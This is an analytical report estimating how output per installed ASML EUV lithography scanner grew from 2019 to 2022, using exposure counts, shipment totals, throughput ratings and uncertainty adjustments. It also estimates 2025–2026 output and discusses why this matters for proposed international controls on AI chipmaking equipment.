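# Growth in output per installed EUV scanner since 2019, and how far it could continue without new scanners

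## What an EUV scanner's output is and how it is counted

An EUV scanner prints chip patterns on silicon wafers using extreme ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Shorter wavelengths print finer detail, and only the most intricate layers of an advanced chip need a wavelength this short. Older machines that use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light print the rest. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of EUV scanners. It also makes DUV machines and expects chipmakers to need both kinds for many years.

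EUV scanners come in two families, which the industry calls Low-NA and High-NA. The Low-NA models, named NXE, have a numerical aperture of 0.33, and the High-NA models, named EXE, have one of 0.55. Numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics take in. A wider cone resolves finer features, so the EXE can resolve 8 nanometres and the NXE 13. According to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*, ASML shipped 48 EUV scanners and recognised revenue on just two High-NA machines in 2025. The current Low-NA model, the NXE:3800E, costs about $180 million, and the High-NA EXE:5200B costs about $380 million.

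Few companies can use a machine that expensive. The main buyers are TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung and SK hynix in South Korea, and Intel in the United States. The Belgian research institute imec has bought one for development work. *EUV Industrialization*, a set of ASML slides by Maas, Lercel and colleagues (2023), also maps existing or planned EUV factories at Micron in the United States and Rapidus in Japan. ASML has never sold an EUV scanner to a customer in China, where export restrictions have blocked sales since 2019.

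It makes sense to measure output from 2019 because chipmakers had previously used EUV scanners mainly to develop processes, and a scanner used for development may expose fewer wafers than it could. TSMC began volume production on its N7+ process in the second quarter of 2019 and described it as the industry's first commercially available EUV process (TSMC, 2019). By then, its scanners had reached the availability TSMC wanted for mass production, and their light sources ran at more than 250 watts in daily operation.

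### One wafer through the scanner

A robot called the wafer handler picks up a wafer, a silicon disc 300 millimetres across and coated with a light-sensitive film, and sets it on one of two tables inside the machine. While one wafer is under the light, sensors measure the other, and then the tables change places. The sensors produce a three-dimensional map of the wafer's surface, accurate to nanometres, which the scanner needs to place the pattern precisely. According to Design News' *A Speedy Machine for Wafer Makers*, the machine has a second table because measuring nearly doubles the time a wafer spends inside, and doing the two jobs one after the other would greatly reduce output.

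The pattern for one layer sits on a mask, at four times its final size. The mask sweeps through a narrow slit of light while the wafer moves in the opposite direction, until the whole pattern is printed on one rectangle of the wafer, called a field. The largest field an NXE scanner can print is 26 by 33 millimetres. The table then moves the wafer to the next position and the sweep repeats. About 96 full-size fields cover a wafer. Their combined area is about 16% larger than the wafer's because fields at the rim hang over the edge. After the last field is printed, the handler removes the wafer. ASML's *Mechanics & mechatronics* describes the same cycle for its scanners in general, which load a wafer, print the pattern in almost 100 places and unload it.

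In *TWINSCAN NXE:3600D*, ASML rates that model at at least 160 wafers per hour, which is at most 22.5 seconds per wafer and less than a quarter of a second per field.

The scanner's speed depends partly on its mechanics and partly on the dose, which is the light energy, in millijoules, that each square centimetre of wafer must receive. A higher dose requires a slower sweep unless the light source is stronger. ASML rates one older model, the NXE:3400C, at 170 wafers per hour at 20 mJ/cm² and 135 at 30 mJ/cm². Raising the dose by half lowers the speed by only about a fifth because stepping between fields and swapping tables take the same time at any dose.

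### Exposures and finished wafers

A wafer leaves the scanner with the pattern for one more layer, but it is far from finished. Other machines develop the film, etch the pattern and deposit new material before the wafer returns for its next EUV layer. Each pass through the scanner is one exposure. A finished wafer, with complete chips on it, has been through the scanner at least once for every EUV layer. According to figures in SemiWiki's report of a 2022 ASML talk, that means roughly ten or more passes at the 5-nanometre generation and about twenty at 3 nanometres.

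ASML counts passes when it publishes a number of "wafers exposed". Its running total is too large to be a count of separate wafers. The total was above 100 million by early 2023, whereas TSMC, the largest EUV user, had capacity in 2019 for about 12 million wafers of this size a year across all its processes, most of them without EUV.

The exposure is also the right unit for judging a scanner, because exposing wafers is the work it does. If a chipmaker moves to a process with twice as many EUV layers, each scanner supports half as many finished wafers, even though it exposes them no more slowly.

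### Rated and actual output

A rated throughput holds only under stated conditions. For the NXE:3400B, ASML specified 125 wafers per hour at a dose of 20 mJ/cm², with 96 fields of 26 by 33 millimetres on each wafer. ASML rates its newer Low-NA models at 30 mJ/cm², and Tom's Hardware lists the High-NA EXE:5200B at 175 wafers per hour at 50 mJ/cm², so comparing models by wafers per hour alone can mislead. Maas and colleagues state the NXE:3800E's throughput for a clean collector, the mirror that gathers light from the source's tin plasma. As the collector gets dirty, it reflects less light and the scanner slows down.

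Output in a factory is lower. At 160 wafers per hour, an NXE:3600D would expose 3,840 wafers in 24 hours. The best day Maas and colleagues recorded on a customer's NXE:3600D, in February 2022, was a little over 3,000 wafers, and the best week averaged just over 2,900 a day. Over the whole of 2022, 51 scanners exposed more than half a million wafers each, an average of at least about 1,370 a day. ASML had shipped 181 scanners of the NXE:3400B and later models by the end of that year, so most of them either ran below that pace or arrived too late to reach half a million.

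Downtime is the most visible cause. Cutress (2019), in *EUV Wafers Processed and TwinScan Machine Uptime*, gave ASML's average uptime as about 75%, or about 85% for customers who accepted fewer updates, because the scanner is down while engineers install them. SemiWiki reported that by 2022 availability was a little under 90% for EUV scanners overall and about 93% for the NXE:3600D.

A scanner that is available 90% of the time but delivers less than half its rated output must be losing output to something besides downtime. Uptime includes hours when the scanner has no wafers to expose and hours when engineers use it for tests. Chipmakers may also use a higher dose than the rating assumes, or print smaller fields and therefore more of them. New scanners add to the gap because they take time to set up. Cutress (2020), in *TSMC*, put the time from the arrival of the parts to a calibrated, usable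 scanner at up to six months. If 25 scanners were delivered evenly over a year and each took six months to become usable, twelve or thirteen at any time would count as shipped but produce nothing.

### The accounting identity

These quantities fit together in one line:

total exposures = average number of scanners × rated wafers per hour × hours in the period × fraction of rated output achieved

The rated figure is the average over all scanners in the fleet, at one common dose. Dividing both sides by the number of scanners gives output per scanner.

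The last term is calculated rather than measured directly, by dividing the exposures that took place by the exposures the fleet would have made at full rated speed around the clock. It therefore includes the effects of downtime, idle hours and ramp-up, as well as any error in the other terms. If chipmakers raise their doses while the ratings stay at 30 mJ/cm², the fraction falls even if the scanners run for just as many hours.

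Suppose a hypothetical fleet has 100 scanners, rated at an average of 150 wafers per hour each, and achieves half its rated output. Over the 8,760 hours in a year, it would make 100 × 150 × 8,760 × 0.5 = 65.7 million exposures. That is 657,000 per scanner, or 1,800 per scanner per day.

Suppose ASML delivers 25 new scanners rated at 200 wafers per hour, and all of them work for the full year. Alternatively, suppose it delivers none, but upgrades raise the existing 100 scanners from 150 to 160 wafers per hour.

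| | Starting year | 25 faster scanners delivered | No deliveries, old scanners upgraded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of scanners | 100 | 125 | 100 |
| Average rated wafers per hour | 150 | 160 | 160 |
| Fraction of rated output achieved | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Total exposures | 65.7 million | 87.6 million | 70.1 million |
| Exposures per scanner | 657,000 | 700,800 | 700,800 |

Output per scanner rises by 6.7% in both cases. Using the machines better, so that the achieved fraction rises from 50% to a little over 53%, would give the same increase without an upgrade.

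### Faster models and better installed scanners

The two cases look the same in an average, but only the second can continue once deliveries stop. In the first, the faster-model effect, the average rose because faster machines joined the fleet, although no old scanner improved. The second is installed-scanner improvement, which covers upgrades, more running time, lower doses and better scheduling on machines that customers already own.

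Published explanations of the growth tend to combine gains from new models with improvements to installed scanners. Maas and colleagues credited the rise in wafers per day to higher scanner throughput, more mature systems and customers' own optimisation of process and operations, without saying how much each contributed. The higher throughput could come from either source. Some of it requires a new model: ASML's *TWINSCAN NXE:3800E* attributes that scanner's extra speed to a new lower section, with a new wafer handler and faster wafer stages, and to a stronger light source. Some can be added to machines already installed. The NXE:3800E began shipping in 2024 at 195 wafers per hour and, Tom's Hardware reports, can be upgraded to 230. The additional 35 wafers per hour come from a field upgrade, so they count as installed-scanner improvement on any scanner upgraded after it entered service.

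Past deliveries would keep adding to growth for a while after the last scanner shipped. Machines still in ramp-up would enter production over the following months, and a scanner that started work in November would contribute twelve months of output the next year instead of two. Non-delivery growth, meaning all growth in exposures that would occur without new deliveries, therefore includes a temporary boost at the start, on top of whatever the installed machines gain.

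### Why the question matters for policy

Some proposals for international control of AI would limit computing power by restricting chipmaking equipment. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty under which any transfer of AI-chip manufacturing equipment, even between member states, would need the consensus of an executive council led by the United States and China. It treats equipment more strictly than chips because a chip is useful for a few years, while a factory can keep making chips long after its owner has left the treaty. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes production quotas for AI chips and an international register of critical equipment, with EUV scanners in its top tier. Of the eight proposals compared in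 *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), only these two include export controls on chipmaking equipment. If such controls stopped deliveries, they would fix the number of scanners, the first term of the identity, but the rating and the achieved fraction could still rise. A fixed fleet whose output per scanner grew by 5% a year would double its exposures in about 14 years, and at 10% a year in about seven. A quota on chips would still cap production as scanners improved, but spare capacity would grow. Scher and colleagues want the power to cap production because spare capacity would let a country break out of the treaty quickly. Controls can also apply to machines already installed. Tom's Hardware reports that servicing restrictions forbid ASML to raise the throughput of its installed systems in China, which are all DUV machines, by more than 1%.

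## Wafers exposed per scanner, from 2019 to today

An ASML slide by Maas and colleagues plots the running total of wafers exposed on EUV scanners against the running total of scanners shipped, for each quarter from the start of 2019 to the first quarter of 2023. Output per scanner can be calculated from these two totals.

| End of | Wafers exposed, running total | Scanners shipped, running total |
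|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 4 million | 27 |
| 2019 | 10 million | 53 |
| 2020 | 26 million | 85 |
| 2021 | 59 million | 127 |
| March 2022 | 70 million | 136 |
| 2022 | 111 million | 181 |
| March 2023 | 124 million | 190 |

The figure of 70 million comes from an earlier version of the same chart, which van Schoot (2022) showed in *High NA EUV* at the previous year's workshop. SemiWiki also reported about 70 million. The figure of 27 scanners at the end of 2018 is the 53 that ASML had shipped by the end of 2019 minus the 26 it shipped during 2019.

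### From running totals to output per scanner

The number of exposures made in a year is the total at the end of that year minus the total at the end of the year before. For 2019, that is 10 million minus 4 million, or 6 million.

The number of scanners rose throughout 2019, so exposures per scanner are better calculated from the average count over the year than from the year-end count. There were 27 scanners at the start of the year and 31, 38, 45 and 53 at the ends of the four quarters. Averaging the start and end counts for each quarter gives 29, 34.5, 41.5 and 49, and the mean of those is 38.5 scanners. Dividing 6 million exposures by 38.5 gives about 156,000 per scanner. Dividing by the year-end count of 53 would give only 113,000, because it would treat a machine that arrived in December as if it had worked since January.

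Quarterly figures matter most when deliveries bunch together. In 2020, ASML shipped two scanners in the first quarter and fourteen in the third.

| Period | Exposures | Average number of scanners | Exposures per scanner | Per scanner per day | Growth on previous year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 6 million | 38.5 | 156,000 | 427 | |
| 2020 | 16 million | 65.5 | 244,000 | 667 | 57% |
| 2021 | 33 million | 103.8 | 318,000 | 871 | 30% |
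| 2022 | 52 million | 150.8 | 345,000 | 945 | 8% |
| January to March 2023 | 13 million | 185.5 | 70,000 | 779 | |

Between 2019 and 2022, yearly exposures rose almost ninefold. The average number of scanners nearly quadrupled, and each scanner exposed about 2.2 times as many wafers, an average gain of 30% a year. Most of that gain came early. Yearly exposures per scanner rose by 88,000 in 2020, 74,000 in 2021 and 27,000 in 2022, so growth slowed in absolute as well as percentage terms.

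Output also varied widely between scanners. The 51 scanners that each exposed more than half a million wafers in 2022 made at least 25.5 million of the year's 52 million exposures. The rest of the fleet, which averaged about 100 scanners over the year, made at most 26.5 million, or 266,000 each.

The number of scanners above half a million wafers grew much faster than the fleet average. Maas and colleagues counted none in 2019, one in 2020, 15 in 2021 and 51 in 2022. The count is a poor measure of the rate of growth, because it can jump when many scanners just below the threshold improve slightly. But it suggests that scanners already in full production were still improving in 2022, when the fleet average had almost stopped rising.

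### How much the result could be off

ASML gives its exposure totals in whole millions, so rounding affects the earliest estimates most. If ASML rounded to the nearest million, the 4 million at the end of 2018 could be 3.5 to 4.5 million, and the 10 million a year later could be 9.5 to 10.5 million. Exposures in 2019 would then be between 5 and 7 million, and output per scanner between 130,000 and 182,000. By 2022, the same rounding changes output per scanner by only 2% either way.

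Growth could therefore have been anywhere from 26% to 100% in 2020, 19% to 43% in 2021, and 3% to 14% in 2022. Even allowing for rounding, growth was slowest in 2022.

An independent figure helps narrow the starting total. According to Tom's Hardware's *AMSL*, ASML told a semiconductor conference in 2019 that EUV scanners had processed 4.5 million wafers from 2011 to late 2018, 2.5 million of them in 2018. Starting from 4.5 million lowers the estimate for 2019 to 5.5 million exposures, or 143,000 per scanner, and raises the estimated 2019–2022 gain from 2.2 times to 2.4 times.

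The scanner count includes machines still in ramp-up. Setting one up takes up to six months, according to Cutress, so a simple correction is to compare each year's exposures with the scanner count from two quarters earlier. The average for 2022 then falls from 150.8 scanners to 126, and exposures per working scanner rise to 413,000.

The same step for 2019 requires delivery figures for the second half of 2018, which the slide doesn't include. If ASML shipped five scanners a quarter in that period, about the pace of early 2019, an average of 27 scanners were working in 2019, and each exposed about 223,000 wafers. Assuming four or seven a quarter instead changes the wafers per scanner by less than 4%.

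With this lag, output per scanner grew by a factor of 1.8 from 2019 to 2022 instead of 2.2, with yearly rates of 41%, 25% and 5%. Part of the apparent 2.2-fold growth came from a larger proportion of shipped scanners being ready for work, as the share still in ramp-up fell from about 30% in 2019 to 16% in 2022.

The lag may also have changed. In its results for the fourth quarter of 2022, ASML described a "fast shipment" process that gets machines to customers sooner by skipping some testing in its own factory and leaving the final tests to the customer's site. If the average lag lengthened from two quarters in 2021 to three in 2022, output per working scanner grew by 15% in 2022, not 5%. The 15% is an illustration, because it is unclear how many scanners ASML shipped this way, but the slowdown in 2022 could be milder than the table suggests.

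The scanner count starts with the NXE:3400B, but the wafer count almost certainly includes wafers exposed on earlier machines such as the NXE:3300B and NXE:3350B. Of the 4.5 million wafers that Tom's Hardware reported, 2 million were exposed before 2018, when older models made up much of the EUV fleet. The total for newer scanners alone was probably well below 4 million at the end of 2018.

If customers kept using the older machines, leaving them out of the fleet count overstates output per scanner, most of all in 2019, when there were few new scanners. Adding a hypothetical dozen of them to the fleet in every year lowers the 2019 figure to 119,000 and the 2022 figure to 320,000, which raises the gain to 2.7 times. Leaving them out would therefore understate the gain, the opposite of the effect of ramp-up.

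| Assumption | Exposures per scanner, 2019 | Exposures per scanner, 2022 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts as published | 156,000 | 345,000 | 2.2 times |
| Rounding that gives the smallest gain | 182,000 | 338,000 | 1.9 times |
| Rounding that gives the largest gain | 130,000 | 352,000 | 2.7 times |
| 4.5 million exposures by the end of 2018 | 143,000 | 345,000 | 2.4 times |
| Scanners start work two quarters after shipment | 223,000 | 413,000 | 1.8 times |
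| Twelve older scanners still in use | 119,000 | 320,000 | 2.7 times |

The lowest plausible gain is about 1.6 times, using the two-quarter lag and the least favourable rounding. It assumes a total of only 3.5 million exposures by the end of 2018, a million fewer than ASML reported at the conference. Starting from ASML's 4.5 million, the gain is 2.0 times with the lag and 2.4 times without it. Output per scanner therefore roughly doubled in three years, or slightly more, growing about 26% to 34% a year. The slowdown in 2022 remains under all of these adjustments.

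Shipments also overstate the fleet if customers have retired any scanners. Retirements are unlikely to have made much difference by 2022, when the oldest machines in the count were about five years old.

### The dip in early 2023

ASML's running total of wafers exposed on EUV scanners rose from 111 million to 124 million in the first quarter of 2023. An average of 185.5 scanners exposed those 13 million wafers over 90 days, or 779 per scanner per day. That was about 18% below the 2022 average of 945. At the 2022 rate, the fleet would have exposed nearly 16 million wafers.

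Rounding cannot explain the whole fall. Output per scanner fell by 25% if the true increase was 12 million, and by about 10% if it was 14 million, the most the rounded totals allow.

Exposures per scanner per day fell by a similar amount, 16%, from the first quarter of 2022, when the total rose by 11 million, or 929 exposures per scanner per day. This year-on-year comparison is less reliable because rounding affects two small numbers instead of one, and in the extreme case it could account for nearly all of the difference.

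New machines still in ramp-up do not explain the fall either. ASML shipped 18 scanners in the last quarter of 2022, the most in any quarter on the slide, and many of them would have been idle in January. But dividing each quarter's exposures by the number of scanners that had shipped by two quarters earlier still gives an 18% fall in output per scanner, from 1,131 exposures a day to 923.

The date of the last count is a more serious source of doubt. The slide gives the date of the 124 million exposures only as the first quarter of 2023. If ASML took the count around 15 March instead of 31 March, 13 million exposures would fit the 2022 rate and there would be no dip. The last date label on the weekly productivity chart in the same presentation is week 6, in mid-February, so some of the data may well predate the end of the quarter. But the exposure count is very unlikely to be that old, because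 13 million exposures by mid-February would mean more than 1,600 per scanner per day, about 75% above the 2022 average.

If the fall was real, weak demand for chips is the most likely cause. Exposures per scanner fall when chipmakers have fewer wafers to expose, because idle scanners still count as installed. ASML reported in its 2023 annual report that chip companies were trying to manage their inventories in some markets that year, while interest rates and fear of recession weighed on the economy. On its April results call, ASML (2024) said it expected the industry to recover from the downturn in the second half of the year.

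ASML's *Annual Report 2024* attributes part of that year's growth in service sales to higher system utilisation at certain customers, which implies that those customers used their systems less in 2023. This supports idle time as an explanation for the 18% fall, but the statement covers DUV machines as well as EUV scanners and gives no number, so it doesn't show how much of the fall came from idle time.

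Weak demand might also have affected the figures for 2022. Based on the extra count from March of that year, output averaged 929 exposures per scanner per day in the first quarter and 949 over the rest of the year, so it hardly grew after the winter. If chipmakers had already begun to cut production late in the year, then capacity per scanner grew by more than the 8% growth in actual output.

### The missing counts after March 2023

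The 124 million is the latest total found for the whole fleet. ASML may have published a newer one, perhaps in Peter Vanoppen's presentation on EUV products at its *Investor Day 2024*.

The more recent known totals cover only High-NA scanners. The *Strategic report* in ASML's 2025 annual report puts the number of wafers run on High-NA systems at more than 400,000 by the end of 2025. By mid-July 2026 the total had passed 1.35 million, and ten High-NA scanners were running at four customers, according to Bits&Chips' *ASML expects high-NA EUV to reach production-grade availability by year end*.

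Those two numbers imply roughly 500 exposures per scanner per day (about 950,000 exposures in six and a half months, divided among ten scanners). The true average was probably higher, since some of the ten may have started during the period. High-NA scanners have already reached about the 2019 average for Low-NA scanners, even though they expose about twice as many fields per wafer (188 half-size fields, according to van Schoot). But the 1.35 million High-NA exposures are a tiny fraction of the Low-NA total and don't show how the Low-NA fleet has performed since 2023.

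### Deliveries from 2023 to 2026

The number of scanners is easier to follow, although sources count them differently. Maas and colleagues counted shipments, whereas ASML's annual reports count "recognised" systems, meaning those whose revenue ASML has booked. The two counts can be close. ASML shipped 42 EUV scanners and reported revenue from 42 in 2021, and it shipped 12 and recognised 11 in the first quarter of 2024.

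Fast shipments can make the number of scanners shipped in a year differ from the number recorded as sales, because ASML books the revenue only when the customer formally accepts the machine. A scanner that left the factory in late 2022 could count as a sale in 2023, so the 2023 sales count is a poor guide to that year's shipments. ASML shipped nine scanners in the first quarter of 2023. If its full-year total fell between four times that number and the 2022 total of 54, ASML shipped between 36 and 54 scanners in 2023.

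ASML's *Financial performance* lists 44 EUV systems recognised in revenue in 2024 (42 Low-NA and two High-NA) and 48 in 2025 (44 Low-NA and four High-NA). The 2025 High-NA figure corrects the two given in Tom's Hardware's roadmap article.

In July 2026, ASML (2026) put its Low-NA capacity for the year at around 65 systems and planned to add 30% for 2027, which would make about 85. StatementDog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of the results call, also gives 65 as the number ASML expected to ship in 2026. It puts the increase at more than 45%, which is consistent with the 2025 total of 44 Low-NA systems.

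| Year | Low-NA scanners added | Total shipped by year end | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 54 | 181 | Shipments |
| 2023 | 36 to 54 | 217 to 235 | Nine shipped by March, the rest estimated |
| 2024 | 42 | 259 to 277 | Systems recognised in revenue |
| 2025 | 44 | 303 to 321 | Systems recognised in revenue |
| 2026 | about 65 | 368 to 386 | ASML's expectation in July 2026 |

In 2023, Maas and colleagues reported that ASML planned to ship 90 Low-NA scanners a year by 2025 or 2026. It sold about half that many in 2025.

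### An estimate for 2025 and 2026

With no exposure count for these years, output per scanner can only be estimated. A low and a high case give a reasonable range.

In the low case, the average scanner recovered from the dip but did no better in 2025 than in 2022, exposing 345,000 wafers. This seems too pessimistic. ASML reported higher use of its machines at certain customers in both 2024 and 2025, and the scanners it delivered in those years were faster than most of the existing fleet. It also carried out a significant number of field upgrades on the NXE:3800E in 2025. Output could have fallen below the low case only if something offset all of this, such as a large rise in the dose chipmakers use.

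In the high case, the average scanner exposed 500,000 wafers in 2025, 45% more than in 2022. Only the 51 busiest scanners exceeded that level in 2022. The 2022 average would also reach about 500,000 if every scanner's output rose in the same proportion as throughput did from the NXE:3600D (160 wafers per hour) to the upgraded NXE:3800E (230). The 2025 average could have been higher still, because part of the 2022 fleet was slower than the NXE:3600D and had more room to improve. But most of the scanners in use in 2025 were older than the NXE:3800E, so a higher average would have required large gains on those machines too.

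| Estimate for 2025 | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of Low-NA scanners | 281 | 299 |
| Exposures per scanner | 345,000 | 500,000 |
| Total exposures | 97 million | 150 million |
| Yearly growth in output per scanner since 2022 | 0% | 13% |

On its July 2025 results call, ASML (2025) expected its advanced customers to add about 30% more EUV capacity that year than in 2024, with about the same number of new systems. The 30% compares the capacity added in each year, and total capacity grew by much less because the 44 new Low-NA scanners joined a fleet of about 270. The forecast still counts against the low case, because each year's deliveries were adding more capacity per machine than the last.

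For 2026, the low case gives about 115 million exposures, and the high case gives about 200 million if output per scanner kept growing by 13%. Weak demand probably didn't limit scanner use this time. In October, Shilov (2026) reported in *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity* that ASML's customers were eager to secure orders as far ahead as 2030 and that demand would probably exceed supply in 2027 and 2028.

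In the low case, where use stayed at the early-2023 level for the rest of that year, the running total would have reached about 350 million exposures by the end of 2025. In the high case, where output returned to the 2022 rate in April 2023 and rose steadily afterwards, it would have reached about 440 million. A single new total from ASML would narrow this range considerably.

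## Faster models and their rated throughput

A new Low-NA scanner today is about twice as fast as one delivered in early 2019. ASML rates the NXE:3400B, the model it was shipping then, at 112 wafers per hour and the NXE:3800E at 220 or more, both at a dose of 30 mJ/cm². But each year's new machines join a much larger number of old ones, so the average rating of the installed base has risen far more slowly.

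### What limits a scanner's speed

The time a scanner needs for each wafer has two parts:

seconds per wafer = (dose × exposed area ÷ light power reaching the wafer) + time for stage movement and wafer exchange

ASML rates its scanners on wafers with 96 full-size fields, which cover 824 square centimetres. At 30 mJ/cm², each wafer needs 24.7 joules of light. A scanner rated at 160 wafers per hour has 22.5 seconds per wafer to deliver that light and do everything else, and one rated at 220 has 16.4 seconds. The sensors have to measure the next wafer on the other table within the same time, or the exposed wafer has to wait.

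Comparing one machine's ratings at two doses separates exposure time from the time spent on movement and wafer exchange. The NXE:3400C takes 21.2 seconds per wafer at 20 mJ/cm² (170 wafers per hour) and 26.7 seconds at 30 mJ/cm² (135 wafers per hour). The higher dose adds 8.2 joules and 5.5 seconds, so about 1.5 watts of light reach the wafer. At that power, exposure at 30 mJ/cm² takes 16.5 seconds, leaving 10.2 seconds for movement and exchange.

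The light source emits far more than 1.5 watts, but each mirror between the source and the wafer absorbs roughly a third of the light. Maas and colleagues gave approximate source powers of 250 watts for the NXE:3400C, 350 watts for the NXE:3600D and 500 watts for the NXE:3800E. If the same 0.6% of the light reaches the wafer in each model, the times divide as follows.

| Model | Light reaching the wafer | Exposure | Movement and exchange | Total per wafer |
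|---|---|---|---|---|
| NXE:3400C | 1.5 W | 16.5 s | 10.2 s | 26.7 s |
| NXE:3600D | 2.1 W | 11.8 s | 10.7 s | 22.5 s |
| NXE:3800E | 3.0 W | 8.2 s | 8.1 s | 16.4 s |

This calculation did not use the NXE:3800E's launch rating, which can therefore serve as a check on the formula. ASML introduced the model with a 400-watt source, for which the formula gives 10.3 seconds of exposure and 8.1 seconds of movement per wafer, or 195 wafers per hour. This matches the launch rating, though some of the agreement may be luck, since the source powers are only approximate.

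On this estimate, the throughput gain from the NXE:3400C to the NXE:3600D came almost entirely from more light, while the NXE:3800E also needed faster mechanics. A stronger source lets the stages sweep across each field faster, but they then have to accelerate harder at both ends of the sweep. Van Gerven, writing for the Dutch trade magazine Bits&Chips, traced the NXE:3800E's wafer stages to ASML's High-NA programme, where half-size fields make the stages stop and turn about twice as often. Van Schoot, Lok and colleagues, in *The High NA EUV exposure tool*, wrote that High-NA requires about two times the acceleration for the wafer stage and four times for the mask stage. Hummler, the lead engineer for the source, attributed the extra light to a better droplet generator, a more powerful laser, an improved collector and finer control of the plasma.

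Raising source power brings diminishing returns because it shortens only the exposure time. Doubling the NXE:3800E's source power would halve its 8.2 seconds of exposure per wafer but leave the other 8.1 seconds unchanged, so throughput would rise by about a third. heise online's *EUV Lithography* describes ASML's longer-term target of 330 wafers per hour with a 1,000-watt source. Reaching that target would therefore also require faster mechanics or better optics.

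### Ratings at the same dose

| Model | Date | Wafers per hour at 30 mJ/cm² | Seconds per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| NXE:3400B | 2017 | 112 | 32.1 |
| NXE:3400C | Second half of 2019 | 135 | 26.7 |
| NXE:3600D | 2021 | 160 | 22.5 |
| NXE:3800E, at launch | March 2024 | 195 | 18.5 |
| NXE:3800E, full specification | 2025 | 220 | 16.4 |
| NXE:3800E, current configuration | 2026 | 230 | 15.7 |
| NXE:3800F | Expected around 2027 | 260 | 13.8 |

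The ratings up to the NXE:3600D and the rating of 220 for the NXE:3800E come from Maas and colleagues. Other statements by ASML agree with them. Its page on the NXE:3600D claims a 15% to 20% gain over the NXE:3400C, and the ratings show a 19% gain. SEMI's *Affordable EUV Lithography Supporting Logic and DRAM Roadmaps into the Next Decade*, an abstract for a talk by an ASML product manager, gives a 38% gain for the NXE:3800E, which matches the increase from 160 to 220.

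Tom's Hardware's *ASML delivers 3rd generation EUV chipmaking tool for 2nm and beyond* described 220 wafers per hour as a later upgrade to the NXE:3800E's launch configuration. By July 2025, ASML was shipping all new NXE:3800Es with the 220 configuration. According to StatementDog's transcript, ASML expected all its Low-NA deliveries in the second half of 2026 to have the 230 wafers-per-hour configuration.

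The NXE:3800F's throughput is less certain. Tom's Hardware reports a target of over 260 wafers per hour. *阿斯麥2026Q1業績直播* (業績會第一現場, 2026), a machine-made summary of ASML's April 2026 results call, also gives 260. Neither source states the dose, so the table assumes 30 mJ/cm², as for the other NXE models.

Rated throughput is a specification that a machine can sometimes exceed. Customers' NXE:3600D machines had reached their rated 160 wafers per hour by the third quarter of 2021, according to ASML's *Q3 2021 financial results* (2021). In late 2022, ASML ran an NXE:3600D with a more reflective collector at 185 wafers per hour in its own factory.

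### How the choice of dose distorts comparisons

ASML has raised the dose at which it rates its scanners over time. WikiChip, an online reference on chip technology, lists the NXE:3100 of 2010 at up to 10 wafers per hour at 10 mJ/cm², and the NXE:3300B of 2013 at up to 50 at 15 mJ/cm². ASML first rated the NXE:3400B and NXE:3400C at 20 mJ/cm², and it rates later models at 30. Comparing ratings at different doses can exaggerate an improvement or even make it look like a decline.

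| Comparison | Mixed doses | Both at 30 mJ/cm² |
|---|---|---|
| NXE:3400B to NXE:3400C | 112 to 170, up 52% | 112 to 135, up 21% |
| NXE:3400C to NXE:3600D | 170 to 160, down 6% | 135 to 160, up 19% |
| NXE:3400B to NXE:3600D | 125 to 160, up 28% | 112 to 160, up 43% |

Cutress reported in 2019 that ASML was promoting a rise in scanner throughput from a little over 10 wafers per hour in 2014 to between 170 and 175. The later figure depends on a dose of 20 mJ/cm².

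The NXE:3400B is rated at 125 wafers per hour at 20 mJ/cm² and 112 at 30 mJ/cm². These ratings are too close together to describe the same machine, because they would imply that more light reached its wafers than in the newer NXE:3400C. The most likely explanation is that the 125 describes an early version with a weaker light source and the 112 a later one. If the later version had the same 1.5 watts at the wafer as the NXE:3400C, the early version would have processed only about 102 wafers per hour at 30 mJ/cm².

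Chipmakers may also use doses well above 30 mJ/cm². Van Schoot and colleagues reported a test in which printing contact holes, the tiny openings that connect layers of a chip, took 63 mJ/cm² with optics similar to those of a Low-NA scanner. At 60 mJ/cm², the formula gives 105 wafers per hour for the NXE:3600D and 146 for the NXE:3800E, both about a third below their ratings. The NXE:3800E is still 39% faster, almost the same advantage as at 30 mJ/cm². The ratings therefore overstate throughput at high doses, but they still indicate well how much faster one model is than another.

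### The average rating of the installed base

The average depends on how many scanners of each model customers had. Maas and colleagues report combined shipment totals for the NXE:3400B, NXE:3400C and NXE:3600D, so the number of each has to be inferred from launch dates.

A simple version assumes that ASML shipped only NXE:3400Bs until September 2019, only NXE:3400Cs from then until June 2021, and only NXE:3600Ds after that. The real changeovers were more gradual. ASML offered the NXE:3400C from the second half of 2019, but AnandTech's *ASML Ramps Up EUV Scanners Production* reported that supply problems with the new model pushed four deliveries into 2020. ASML credited its record EUV revenue in the third quarter of 2021 partly to the share of NXE:3600Ds, which implies it was still selling the older model too.

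| Year | NXE:3400B | NXE:3400C | NXE:3600D | Average rating, wafers per hour | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 38 | 1 | 0 | 113 | |
| 2020 | 45 | 20 | 0 | 119 | 6% |
| 2021 | 45 | 52 | 6 | 127 | 6% |
| 2022 | 45 | 57 | 49 | 136 | 8% |

The scanner counts are yearly averages, as in the calculation of output per scanner. The average rating for 2022 is (45 × 112 + 57 × 135 + 49 × 160) ÷ 151, or 136 wafers per hour.

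The average rated throughput rose by 21% in three years, while output per scanner grew by a factor of about 2.2. If output had risen only as much as rated throughput, each scanner would have exposed about 189,000 wafers in 2022 instead of 345,000.

Uncertainty about the launch dates makes little difference, since moving both changeovers a quarter earlier or later gives a rise of between 19% and 22%. The rating of the oldest machines matters more. If the NXE:3400Bs ran at 102 wafers per hour throughout, the rise would be 29%. If customers had upgraded them from 102 to 112 during the period, the fleet's total gain would have been about the same, but part of it would count as improvement to installed scanners.

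### ASML's forecasts of machines and capacity

For later years, ASML's sales forecasts help show the mix of models, because they separate the number of machines from the capacity those machines add. In July 2025, ASML forecast that it would add 30% more EUV capacity in 2025 than it had in 2024, with about the same number of systems.

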